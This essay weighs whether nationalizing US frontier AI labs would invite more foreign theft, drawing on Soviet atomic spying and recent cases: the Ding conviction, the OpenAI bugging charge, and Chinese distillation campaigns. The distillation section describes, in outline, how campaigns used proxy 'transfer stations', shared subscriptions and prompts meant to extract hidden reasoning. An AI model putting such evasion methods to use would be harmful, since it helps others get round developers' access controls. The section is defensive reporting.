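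Why the Soviets failed to rebuild is less clear. The new background checks probably helped, and Oscar Seborer's later career gives some idea of how such checks worked, although the Navy, not the commission, employed him. According to Klehr and Haynes, he withdrew his application to Los Alamos and then joined the Navy's main sonar laboratory, where his commanding officer called him a security risk in 1949. A review board overruled the officer. Seborer moved to another Navy office, where he was the only person in his unit without a clearance, and resigned in June 1951. He sailed for Europe a month later and eventually settled in Moscow.

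The Navy checked Seborer, found his Communist associations and limited what he could see, but it did not discover that he was a spy. The FBI learned that only later, through the lawyer Isidore Needleman.

The Soviet cause was also losing its appeal. During the war a sympathizer could tell himself that he was helping an ally against Hitler. By 1948 the Soviet Union was imposing Communist governments on Eastern Europe, which troubled Fuchs. In April 1950 headquarters warned its London officers that other agents might change their views or lose their nerve. It told the officers to set aside time at every meeting for a friendly talk about politics, including the superiority of the Soviet system.

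The effects of disillusion and vetting are hard to separate, because vetting kept out the same people who might have volunteered. Together they probably explain why Soviet intelligence could not replace the sources it had lost. Moscow's interest does not seem to have declined, since it was still trying to get Greenglass back into atomic research in 1949.

### China and the weapons laboratories

Foreign interest in the laboratories outlasted both the commission and the Soviet Union. By the 1990s the laboratories belonged to the Department of Energy, a civilian department, and the University of California ran Los Alamos under contract. In May 1999 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen design information on seven American nuclear warheads, including the W-88, a compact modern warhead for submarine missiles. Part of the evidence came from a man who in 1995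 gave the CIA a Chinese document describing the W-88. The CIA later decided that Chinese intelligence had sent him, and nobody has convincingly explained why China would reveal its own success.

American intelligence agencies agreed that China had obtained secret warhead information by spying and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. They could not say how much of China's progress came from espionage rather than from published material, contacts between scientists and its own research. They had not seen China deploy any new weapon as a result. A group of scholars at Stanford University said the Cox report contained factual errors and unsupported conclusions.

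In a June 1999 report, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers led by former senator Warren Rudman, rejected both the claim that China had learned very little and the claim that it had nearly copied the W-88. But the board was scathing about the Department of Energy, which it thought had ignored security warnings for years and could not reform itself. Later that year Congress put the laboratories under a new, partly independent agency within the department.

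The search for the person who leaked the W-88 design went badly. Investigators concentrated on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, although many people at other sites also had the information. Los Alamos fired him in March 1999. In December a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts, most of them under the Atomic Energy Act, for copying weapons files onto unprotected computers and tapes. The government never charged him with giving secrets to China. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defense information. Prosecutors dropped the other 58, and the judge apologized to him for the government's treatment of him.

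This episode shows that a foreign service can target a civilian-run weapons laboratory without the Communist sympathizers on whom Soviet intelligence had relied. It does not show that government ownership drew China there, because only government-owned laboratories designed nuclear warheads in the United States. China also wanted technology that private companies had. The Cox report accused two American satellite makers, Hughes and Loral, of helping China work out why its rockets had failed without obtaining the required export licenses. The companies had shared their expertise because they wanted to keep launching satellites on Chinese rockets.

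## How are private AI developers targeted now?

Private companies build the most advanced AI models in the United States, including OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They make a better comparison than wartime radar, which private firms built under Army contract. If foreigners already work hard to get these companies' secrets, state custody cannot be the source of the threat.

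A model's weights are probably the most valuable thing a thief could take from a private AI developer. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes weights as billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that represent the model's knowledge. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware and software can run the model. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights secret and lets customers use the model only through systems it controls. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and change these "open-weight" models.

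### A Google engineer and his Chinese start-up

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the supercomputers that train its AI models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. At his trial, prosecutors presented more than 2,000 pages covering Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. As prosecutors described them, the files did not include any model weights.

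In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) quotes an FBI official who called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that prosecutors had not proved this and threw out all seven espionage counts, leaving the trade-secret convictions in place.

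The timing of Ding's contacts helps explain the ruling. Chhabria considered what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023. Ding was dealing at the time with Rongshu, a Chinese start-up that wanted him as its chief technology officer. He then founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document from November 2023 that mentions experience with Google's computing platform and adds, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not apply to a Chinese government program that recruits experts from abroad until late 2023, after the uploads had ended.

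On this evidence, Ding committed commercial theft from which the Chinese state might have benefited. It is unclear whether anyone targeted him. Reuters writes that the start-up was courting him when the thefts began, but Mint dates the start-up's job offer to several months after he started moving files. If Mint is right, he may have been more like a volunteer source looking for a buyer.

Chhabria sentenced Ding on September 1 to 12 months in prison minus one day. The following month, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The sanctions punish his business network but do not revive the espionage charges. Ding is appealing his remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

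### Copying a model through its answers

Chinese companies have taken much more from American developers through distillation, in which a company gives a stronger model many tasks, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The answers are especially useful if they include the model's written reasoning, which is one reason developers often hide it. The copying company gains some of the stronger model's abilities without obtaining its weights.

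Distillation is an ordinary technique, but American officials say that Chinese companies are using it on an industrial scale and in breach of American companies' terms of use. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had made millions of requests since at least late 2024 and extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

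The American developers restrict access from some countries, so the Chinese companies go through gray-market middlemen called "transfer stations," which hide where requests come from. They buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. When a provider blocks one route, their software switches to another. They also check the answers for signs that the provider has tampered with them.

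Providers sometimes tamper with the responses they give to suspicious accounts, and the agencies encourage it. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists some recommended defenses. A developer can look for accounts that run around the clock without the pauses a human would take. It can then show those accounts less detailed reasoning or quietly send their requests to a weaker model.

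Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* summarizes OpenAI's detailed account of one campaign, which began on July 1, 2026, and aimed to make OpenAI's models reveal their hidden reasoning. On July 24 and 25, more than 4,000 users sent up to 16,000 requests that used one particular technique. OpenAI eventually found over 15,000 users with similar prompts and had shut the campaign down by July 28. It linked a core group of them to Moonshot but was not sure that everyone involved belonged to the same group. OpenAI said Moonshot had not hacked its systems, broken any encryption or read stored conversations.

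Business Today raises the possibility that Moonshot used OpenAI's models to train Kimi K3. But Moonshot released K3 on July 16, so the busiest days of the campaign came too late to help with that version.

The agencies' account has a similar problem with dates. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, but they do not say so.

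The agencies also claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, but the public figures are not enough to show this. Developers train leading models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion tokens would be a small part of the total. But worked examples of reasoning can matter far more than their volume suggests, and the agencies presumably have evidence they did not publish. The basic finding, that Chinese companies distill American models heavily, is well supported, because American developers have reported it too.

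The Chinese government's role is less clear. The agencies say that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than that the government ordered the campaigns. The chairmen of two House committees went further in the foreword to a joint report on Chinese AI models, published in November 2026, writing that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The report describes state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing behind leading Chinese developers. Such support gives the government an interest in what these developers copy, but the government need not be directing the copying. Moscow, by contrast, sent its New York officers a list of seven questions about uranium in 1942.

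Distillation also depends on American companies selling access to their models. The copiers are paying customers, much as Soviet engineers visited American factories for business reasons provided by Amtorg. The House committees also found that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

### The recorder behind the television

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI employees found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025, with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations. They say meetings in the room often covered unpublished research,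 product plans and the company's dealings with governments. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty.

After the listening device was found, OpenAI put a camera in the room. According to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, the FBI says the camera recorded Alfozan entering and checking behind the television. He had no permission to use the room. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

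In October the case looked as if it might involve the Saudi state. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* describes a court filing in which prosecutors said Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to come home and join a new AI initiative. Alfozan agreed, but said he would not leave until his shares in OpenAI had vested. The FBI arrested him three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket. Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* reports that the Saudi consulate then offered to pay his entire bond. Judge Alex Tse found the offer suspicious and kept him in jail.

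By late November the government had narrowed its position. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that the engineer had spied, taken trade secrets or worked for another country. A week later they told the court that one of his devices held 540 recordings, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and that they had found trade-secret material on his computer.

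On November 24 Tse released Alfozan on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. "The government doesn’t have that." Alfozan's trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027, though his lawyers want to postpone it.

The messages show that a well-connected Saudi wanted to hire Alfozan, but not that anyone in Saudi Arabia asked him for recordings. A consulate may also help a citizen in trouble for ordinary reasons. Asianet Newsable reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, cited the case as evidence of how far people will go against American companies, but did not call it state-sponsored. Until prosecutors produce more, the case is an unproven accusation against one employee, and we can learn little from it about any government's targeting.

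### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

As of late November 2026, no developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of weights from a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). Ding took other material, the distillers took models' answers, and OpenAI has found no sign that Alfozan took weights.

At the end of September, Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents Silicon Valley in Congress, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked about every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at their models' weights, and about their defenses. Alper reported in the Reuters story *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few cases of stolen weights are known, and named none. Khanna warned that such a theft by China could wipe out the American lead with a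 single click. His letters are good evidence that Congress is worried, but not that anyone has stolen weights.

Gladstone AI, a consultancy that works on AI and national security, makes the much stronger claim that all the frontier laboratories are almost certainly penetrated. The public cases cannot support this. They include one convicted thief at Google, whom prosecutors could not connect to the Chinese government's purposes, and one accused eavesdropper at OpenAI. Showing that every laboratory is penetrated would require evidence from each one, or a strong general argument that no company could keep out a determined intelligence service.

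The history of the Manhattan Project gives some support to that kind of argument. At least four Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos despite its fence and Army censors, and a company that hires quickly from around the world probably has weaker defenses against insiders. This makes it likely that at least one AI company has a spy, but not almost certain that every company does. "Penetrated" is also vague, since it could mean that an employee passes on gossip or, far more seriously, that a foreign service can copy the weights at will.

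The lack of confirmed cases is not very reassuring. The Army's historians wrote that investigators had stopped any substantial leak, although Moscow already had thousands of pages by then. A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, so the owner may not notice. A company that does notice may hesitate to tell anyone for fear of worrying its customers and investors. Venona and the Vassiliev notebooks revealed much of the Soviet spying decades later, but nobody outside China has a similar source on Chinese intelligence services today.

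### Bomb papers, weights and methods

A foreign state would badly want the weights of an AI developer's finished model and the knowledge that went into making it, including training methods, chip designs and experimental results. The table compares both kinds of secret with the papers that Soviet spies took from the bomb project.

| | Bomb papers | Model weights | Algorithms and engineering knowledge |
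|---|---|---|---|
| What the thief takes | Calculations, drawings and reports, with a few physical samples | Computer files that contain the finished model | Training methods, chip and data-center designs, experimental results |
| How it can leave | A courier carries paper, film or notes | Through a network or on a storage device | In documents, recordings or an employee's head |
| What the thief needs to use it | Physicists, uranium ore, reactors and factories | Enough AI chips and electricity, and software to run the model | Engineers, data, and enough chips to train a new model |
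| How long it stays valuable | Years; a 1945 design worked in 1949 | Probably months to a couple of years, until better models are common | Varies; a trick may last months and a basic insight years |
| Whether remote theft is possible | No; someone had to get at the papers | Yes, if an attacker can break into the computers that hold them | For files, yes; for what people know, only by talking to them or listening in |

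The largest difference from the Manhattan Project is how soon a thief can use what was stolen. The Soviet Union took four years to turn a stolen description of the plutonium bomb into a test, because it first had to find uranium and build a reactor. A country that already has AI data centers, the equivalent of the reactor, would still need software that fits the stolen model, but its engineers could probably have the model running within weeks. A country short of advanced chips could still run the model, though for fewer tasks at a time.

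The thief could also remove the developer's safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee says doing this to an open-weight model takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Stolen weights would be just as vulnerable, since the developer could no longer control how anyone used them.

But stolen weights lose their value faster than a stolen bomb design. According to the same House report, an American developer found in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone who had stolen the Mythos weights in the spring would therefore have gained about five months in that skill. Rivals may take longer to match other abilities, and five months could matter a great deal in a war. Still,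 a thief who wants to keep up has to steal again each time the developer trains a better model.

Algorithms and engineering knowledge are more like the bomb papers, because they help only a country that can build things with them. Ding's files described how to connect thousands of chips into a supercomputer. To use the files, Zhisuan would have needed the chips, the money and engineers good enough to adapt Google's designs, just as Kurchatov needed graphite, uranium and physicists who could check what Fuchs had written. But someone with this knowledge can train new models, whereas a copy of the weights is only one model.

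Some of the most useful secrets can be stated in one sentence. Fuchs and Hall may have helped Moscow most by reporting that a plutonium gun bomb would fizzle. An AI laboratory that has spent months on a failed approach has a similar secret, which its staff could easily mention in a meeting. A hidden recorder would be a good way to learn it, though of little use for stealing model weights.

### Would these companies attract more spies if the state owned them?

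Foreign companies have been copying American models on a large scale for about two years, though none of the developers has been nationalized. The models are worth copying, and Chinese companies can access them. Like the Soviet thefts from private firms in the 1930s, this copying makes it hard to argue that government ownership is what puts a technology at risk.

The current cases do not show whether state custody would add to the threat. The best-documented campaigns were run by companies that want better models to sell. Such a company has no particular reason to care who owns OpenAI, as long as it can buy access. An intelligence service might care a lot, since a government project would probably hold military plans as well as models. The NKGB's orders and staffing plans show roughly how hard it was trying in 1943. No comparable papers exist for any foreign service's current work against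 AI companies, so nobody can say whether these services are already doing all they can or holding much of their effort in reserve.

The signal explanation is no easier to test, because Washington already treats private AI development as a matter of state. When the Department of Justice announced Alfozan's arrest, Clayton called winning the "super intelligence race" a national security prerogative, and the FBI's director said that protecting the technology was among the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. Foreign governments can already see that the United States thinks AI is important, so they might learn little from a takeover. It might also persuade those that still have doubts, as Hiroshima persuaded Stalin.

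## Would nationalizing frontier AI attract more theft than it prevents?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some kind of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI.

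Aschenbrenner expected the national security agencies to take close control of the work, because he thought companies could not keep it secret on their own. The commission mainly wanted long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-center companies, and priority for supplies. Under those contracts, the government would help fund frontier AI without taking over its security. The Army gave DuPont a contract, but it also decided who could work on the bomb and what they could know. A nationalized AI project would need the same kind of control over its staff and information.

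### What has Washington done?

By early December 2026 the US government had not nationalized any AI developer. When TIME asked President Donald Trump on September 28 whether he would nationalize the leading laboratories, he said no, but he said he might buy shares in them (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He had floated partial public ownership in June (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5 percent stake in July. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

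The government already owns shares on this scale in other industries. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute, a think tank. But a minority shareholder doesn't vet employees or guard data centers, so owning a tenth of OpenAI, as the government does of Intel, would not make the company's secrets any safer.

Trump and technology executives also signed an accord on September 29. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes it as a set of voluntary safety standards. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by January 31, 2027. The controls are mainly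 meant to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly, and they would do little to stop an employee from copying files.

In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". It will consult AI companies, consumers and religious organizations, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the Justice Department's own task force will coordinate AI investigations and counter misuse by foreign states. Neither body runs a laboratory. Anews' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026) reports that Trump called the Justice Department and the FBI his "guardrail", so he is relying mostly on punishing companies after they do something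 wrong.

A foreign government may see an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy as the start of a larger state commitment. If signs of that commitment attract spies, the United States may already be attracting them without the protection of government custody.

### The case for a government project

Aschenbrenner argues for government involvement on the grounds that no company can hold off a determined intelligence service alone. In his 2024 essay series, Situational Awareness, he writes that only the government can subject employees to intense vetting, threaten them with prison for leaking, and draw on the National Security Agency's knowledge of how states attack. He wants data centers as secure as military bases, with no connection to outside networks. Researchers would work in rooms built to prevent eavesdropping, and nobody could run code without a second person's approval.

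Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who thought that China could probably steal AGI weights even after an all-out private security effort, if it made the theft its top priority. The expert said that getting the risk below 10 percent would more or less require a government project. This is one person's guess, and Aschenbrenner doesn't explain its basis. Aschenbrenner also warned that the laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026. Chinese companies have since copied a good deal through distillation, but nobody has publicly shown that they stole such a breakthrough, though a theft like that could stay hidden for years.

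*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (Tschirhart and Stockton, AI Frontiers, 2025) classifies attackers using five security levels from RAND, a research organization. The lowest keeps out amateur hackers. The highest, SL5, would have to stop the best state intelligence services, which can put more than 1,000 people on operations lasting years. While hackers probe the network, other officers can recruit staff or tamper with hardware before it arrives. Specialists can also learn about a model's design from a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions.

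Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, told Tschirhart and Stockton that SL5's strictest rules would apply only to the small groups who work directly with the most advanced models. Training methods would be harder to contain. Aschenbrenner says thousands of people at the laboratories have access to the most important secrets, though he thinks only dozens need the details of any given breakthrough. Groves also wanted to limit secrets to the people who needed them, but he let Los Alamos relax compartmentalization because Oppenheimer said his scientists couldn't do the work otherwise.

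Tschirhart and Stockton make the Manhattan Project sound more secure than it was. They write that the FBI rigorously checked each of nearly 129,000 workers and that people at Los Alamos could not communicate with the outside world. But the routine checks missed Greenglass and Koval, Los Alamos residents could send censored letters, and Hall took a written report on the bomb to New York while on leave. Anyone who cites the project as a model for protecting secrets should expect some to leak.

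### Would one project draw harder attacks?

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare a single Western AGI project with several competing ones in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They accept that a single project would have fewer security systems for an attacker to break, and more money and government help to protect them. But they think it might also provoke more serious attacks, and provoke them earlier, before its defenses were ready.

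A single project might not be a smaller target. Merging five companies would leave one security system to defend instead of five, but the number of people and buildings to protect would depend on how much work the project did. If the government hired more people and built more data centers than the five companies would have, an attacker could have more ways in.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that the motive to steal them would be stronger, and they don't know which effect would be larger. They lean against centralization, but mainly because it would concentrate power.

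They also distinguish China from everyone else. Better security shuts out weaker thieves, such as poorer states. China has one of the most capable intelligence services, and competition with the United States would give it the strongest reason to try harder. So a single project might do more to limit how many countries and groups get a dangerous model than to keep it from China.

One objection to their view is that every extra project adds another chance of catastrophe. Critics usually make this point about AI systems that turn against their makers, but it also applies to theft, since a thief who wants a frontier model needs to break into only one laboratory. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that the government could protect several private projects by supplying security or requiring it. The objection is that a regulator who decides which models companies may train, and how, has effectively centralized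 the work. But the companies would still have separate staffs and networks, which spies would have to get into.

The number of projects is also separate from who controls them. The government has owned two rival nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, since the 1950s. It could also license a single private company to build AGI. Merging companies would leave fewer systems to defend, while state control would bring clearances and guards, and the government could do either without the other.

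### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how better security trades off against more attacks. Suppose foreign services make N attempts to steal a frontier model, each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and no attempt affects another. The chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The average number of thefts is N × p.

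| Who controls the model | Attempts (N) | Chance each succeeds (p) | Chance of at least one theft | Average number of thefts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | 5 | 20% | 67% | 1 |
| State, with three times the attempts | 15 | 5% | 54% | 0.75 |
| State, with six times the attempts | 30 | 5% | 79% | 1.5 |
| Private companies, with six times the attempts | 30 | 20% | 99.9% | 6 |

In this example, government custody makes each attempt only a quarter as likely to succeed. Custody therefore lowers the overall chance of theft if it triples the number of attempts, but not if it increases them sixfold. The break-even point is just under 22 attempts. The chance of at least one theft is 66 percent with 21 attempts and 68 percent with 22, compared with 67 percent for the private companies.

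But attempts might rise to thirty even if the companies stayed private. Aschenbrenner expects every intelligence service to make AI its top priority once it understands what AGI would be worth, which doesn't depend on who owns the laboratories. With thirty attempts, the companies would almost certainly lose a model, and custody would cut the average number of thefts from six to one and a half. Only the attempts that custody itself causes count against it, so the argument over nationalization and theft depends heavily on whether nationalizing would attract more attempts.

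The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts depend on the same weak points. Suppose a government project has a one in ten chance of containing a serious hidden flaw. Each attempt succeeds half the time if the flaw exists and always fails if it doesn't. The average chance per attempt is still 5 percent, but thirty attempts now give only about a 10 percent chance of theft instead of 79 percent, because nine times out of ten there is no flaw to exploit.

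If five companies had separate defenses, each with the same one in ten chance of a flaw, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one was exposed. But a thief who found the flaw would get only that company's secrets, while breaking into a merged project might expose everyone's.

Attempts affect one another as well. A service can learn from a failed approach, and so can the people defending against it.

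N shouldn't include volunteers such as Theodore Hall, whom Moscow made no attempt to recruit. Once he had decided to help, his chance of getting something out of Los Alamos was far higher than 5 percent. The risk from volunteers depends on how many people know the secrets and how likely each is to offer them. If 5,000 employees each had a 1 in 5,000 chance of volunteering, there would be a 63 percent chance of at least one volunteer, even if foreign services made no effort to recruit. If only 500 knew anything worth stealing, the chance would fall to about 10 percent. Limiting access may therefore matter more than deterring foreign services, although Fuchs and Hall both needed access for their work.

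### How many more attempts would custody cause?

The Soviet record gives little reason to expect that government custody alone would greatly increase theft. In its orders, Moscow gave technical reasons for pursuing the bomb, and it planned its largest expansion only after Hiroshima.

China already has AI companies and data centers that could use stolen secrets, and its companies have been copying American models for about two years. Nationalizing the American laboratories therefore has less room to increase China's interest in stealing from them. But Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that China's leaders were probably not yet convinced about AGI and had not made their most extreme efforts. If they still have doubts, nationalization could convince them. It would then cause many of the new attempts at theft, which is the worst case for nationalization.

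The historical evidence is ambiguous about how strongly a rival would react to such a signal. News of the Allied commitment helped start the NKGB's intelligence work on the bomb, but it did not lead the Soviet government to spend heavily on its own bomb program. Intelligence services may react sooner than their governments because spying is cheap compared with building factories.

The timing of attacks could matter as much as their number. The Army needed about eleven months to take over the bomb work, and the Soviets did not have good enough sources in the United States to exploit the transition. Arnold (2025) says in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that building secure data centers takes years. If Washington announced a takeover before it had built them, foreign hackers would have a strong reason to steal what they could while the models were still on company networks.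 Hadshar and Davidson worry about this kind of earlier attack, and it makes a sudden takeover riskier than a gradual one.

### Would custody make theft harder?

Army security seems to have worked better against outsiders than against people the Army had already let in. A nationalized AI project could have the same weakness if it repeated the Army's mistakes.

One of those mistakes came from hiring fast. The Army drafted technicians by the thousand and sent a trained GRU agent to Oak Ridge. An AI project would start with thousands of company employees, few of them with clearances. Tschirhart and Stockton say a standard government background check can take months or years. The government could stop work until the checks were finished or let people work in the meantime. Groves chose speed when he cleared Oppenheimer, and a government racing China would probably make the same choice.

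Tschirhart and Stockton also point out that, by some measures, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China. Their figure is based on where researchers earned their undergraduate degrees, so it doesn't show the share at American companies. Still, checking the foreign contacts of so many people would be slow, and excluding them would lose much of the available talent. Either step might also miss the spies, since three of the four known Soviet spies at Los Alamos were born in the United States.

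Spies can also get in through allies, as Fuchs did when Groves relied on Britain's clearance of him. An AI project that worked closely with Britain would face a similar problem, and Google DeepMind already has many of its researchers there. The simple remedy is for the United States to check allied staff itself and limit which technical reports it sends abroad, though the British might resent this. A private company with overseas offices has the same weakness, so government custody might help if it gave someone the authority to insist on the checks.

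Government custody could also change how employees feel about their work. Hall's fear of an American monopoly did not depend on Army control, but an engineer who joined a company to make software might object to working on a secret military project. Many would leave rather than spy, and they would take what they knew with them. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to a start-up instead. The government would also have to replace employees' company shares, which now give them a financial reason to protect the company's secrets.

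Governments are not always good at keeping secrets either, as the 1999 review of the nuclear weapons laboratories found. Aschenbrenner's own list of successful state attacks includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. A foreign intelligence service can use such files to identify employees who have debts or relatives abroad. Vetting an AI project's staff for security clearances would create more of these files.

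A single security service could connect scattered warnings like those about Hiskey and Fuchs. But the Justice Department's new task force is supposed to coordinate AI cases without the government owning the laboratories, so better coordination isn't a strong argument for nationalization.

Secrecy could make spies harder to punish. Prosecutors could try Linwei Ding in public because everyone knows that Google builds AI, but a secret government project might quietly remove a thief instead of prosecuting, as the Army did with Hiskey.

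A well-run government project would probably make each theft attempt less likely to succeed than it is at a typical AI company today. The wartime record doesn't show whether success would be four times less likely, as in the calculation, and a rushed takeover might produce almost no improvement in its first year.

### Where the comparison with the bomb breaks down

Soviet intelligence needed an officer or courier near each source to steal the bomb papers, so its small staff in the United States limited how many people it could approach. Hackers in China can attack an American company without leaving home, and a failed attempt may have few consequences for them. The number of attempts could therefore rise much faster than it did in the 1940s. But disconnected data centers are better at stopping hacking than any other threat, so government custody seems more worthwhile than it would if insiders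 like Klaus Fuchs were the only danger.

The Army also never sold access to its product. AI companies do, and a government project might want to, for the revenue or to spread the benefits. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be certain that nobody can extract its weights. Researchers have already recovered part of an OpenAI model by sending it queries. Hiring more guards would not fix this weakness in a government project that kept selling access.

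If the project stopped selling access, Chinese companies could no longer distill its newest models. That might prevent more copying than all the security clearances and fences. But a private company can also keep a model off the market, and customers lose the use of the model under either owner.

China would also have to recruit sources differently than the Soviets did, since Communist ideology is unlikely to win it many volunteers in Silicon Valley today. It can offer money and jobs, and Aschenbrenner imagines a Chinese laboratory paying $100 million to hire someone who knows the secrets. The best defenses against such offers may be good pay and limited access to secrets, neither of which requires a government takeover.

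Stolen weights go out of date much faster than a bomb design, so the average number of thefts may matter more for AI than the chance of at least one. Government custody could be worthwhile even if a theft were still likely, provided it made thefts much less frequent. The exception would be a model that could automate AI research, which Aschenbrenner considers the most frightening case. A single theft could be enough there, because the country that stole the model could use it to build the next one itself.

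### Security help without ownership

Jason Ross Arnold, who has written extensively about the harms of government secrecy, proposes strict state protection for the most dangerous models but thinks a full Manhattan-style program may not be necessary. He would leave low-risk models unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to test them for safety, and the state would enforce secrecy around their weights and any new methods. For high-risk models, he wants government-audited data centers, federal clearances and a classification system that treats the models as state secrets. The government and the companies would share the cost.

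Existing weapons programs suggest that the government can protect secrets without owning the companies that hold them. Aschenbrenner writes that AGI secrets deserve the same protection as the plans for the B-21 bomber and the Columbia-class submarine. Northrop Grumman builds the bomber and General Dynamics builds the submarine. Both are private companies, but their employees need clearances and can go to prison for leaking. Most of the powers on Aschenbrenner's list are therefore available without nationalization.

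Congress could also make certain AI methods secret by law, no matter who discovers them, as it did with information about atomic weapons in 1946. That would give the government power over private researchers who had never taken its money, and it would stop scientists from openly criticizing and improving one another's work.

Such an arrangement can fail, as it did in wartime radar work when Western Electric hired Joel Barr without learning that the Army had just fired him. If several AI companies did classified work, they would need a shared record of everyone who had lost a clearance. The rules would also have to bind every company because, as Aschenbrenner points out, one that accepts a 10 percent slowdown for security could lose to one that doesn't. Voluntary promises like the September accord are therefore a poor substitute for law.

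This kind of protection might attract some attention, since foreign governments would notice new clearances and guards. But officials could introduce it one data center at a time, without announcing a state takeover of AI and without a period when everyone knew tighter security was coming. It would probably provide much of the security of a government project with less risk of provoking a rush of attacks.

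A competently run national project would probably prevent more theft than it attracted, compared with today's companies, because foreign services have strong reasons to attack either way. Its advantage would be much smaller, and might disappear, if private companies operated under Arnold's rules. It would still let one authority decide what to release, and there could be fewer networks to defend. The government would have to weigh those benefits against a dangerous transition, the loss of some of its best researchers, and the chance that one thief could take everything.
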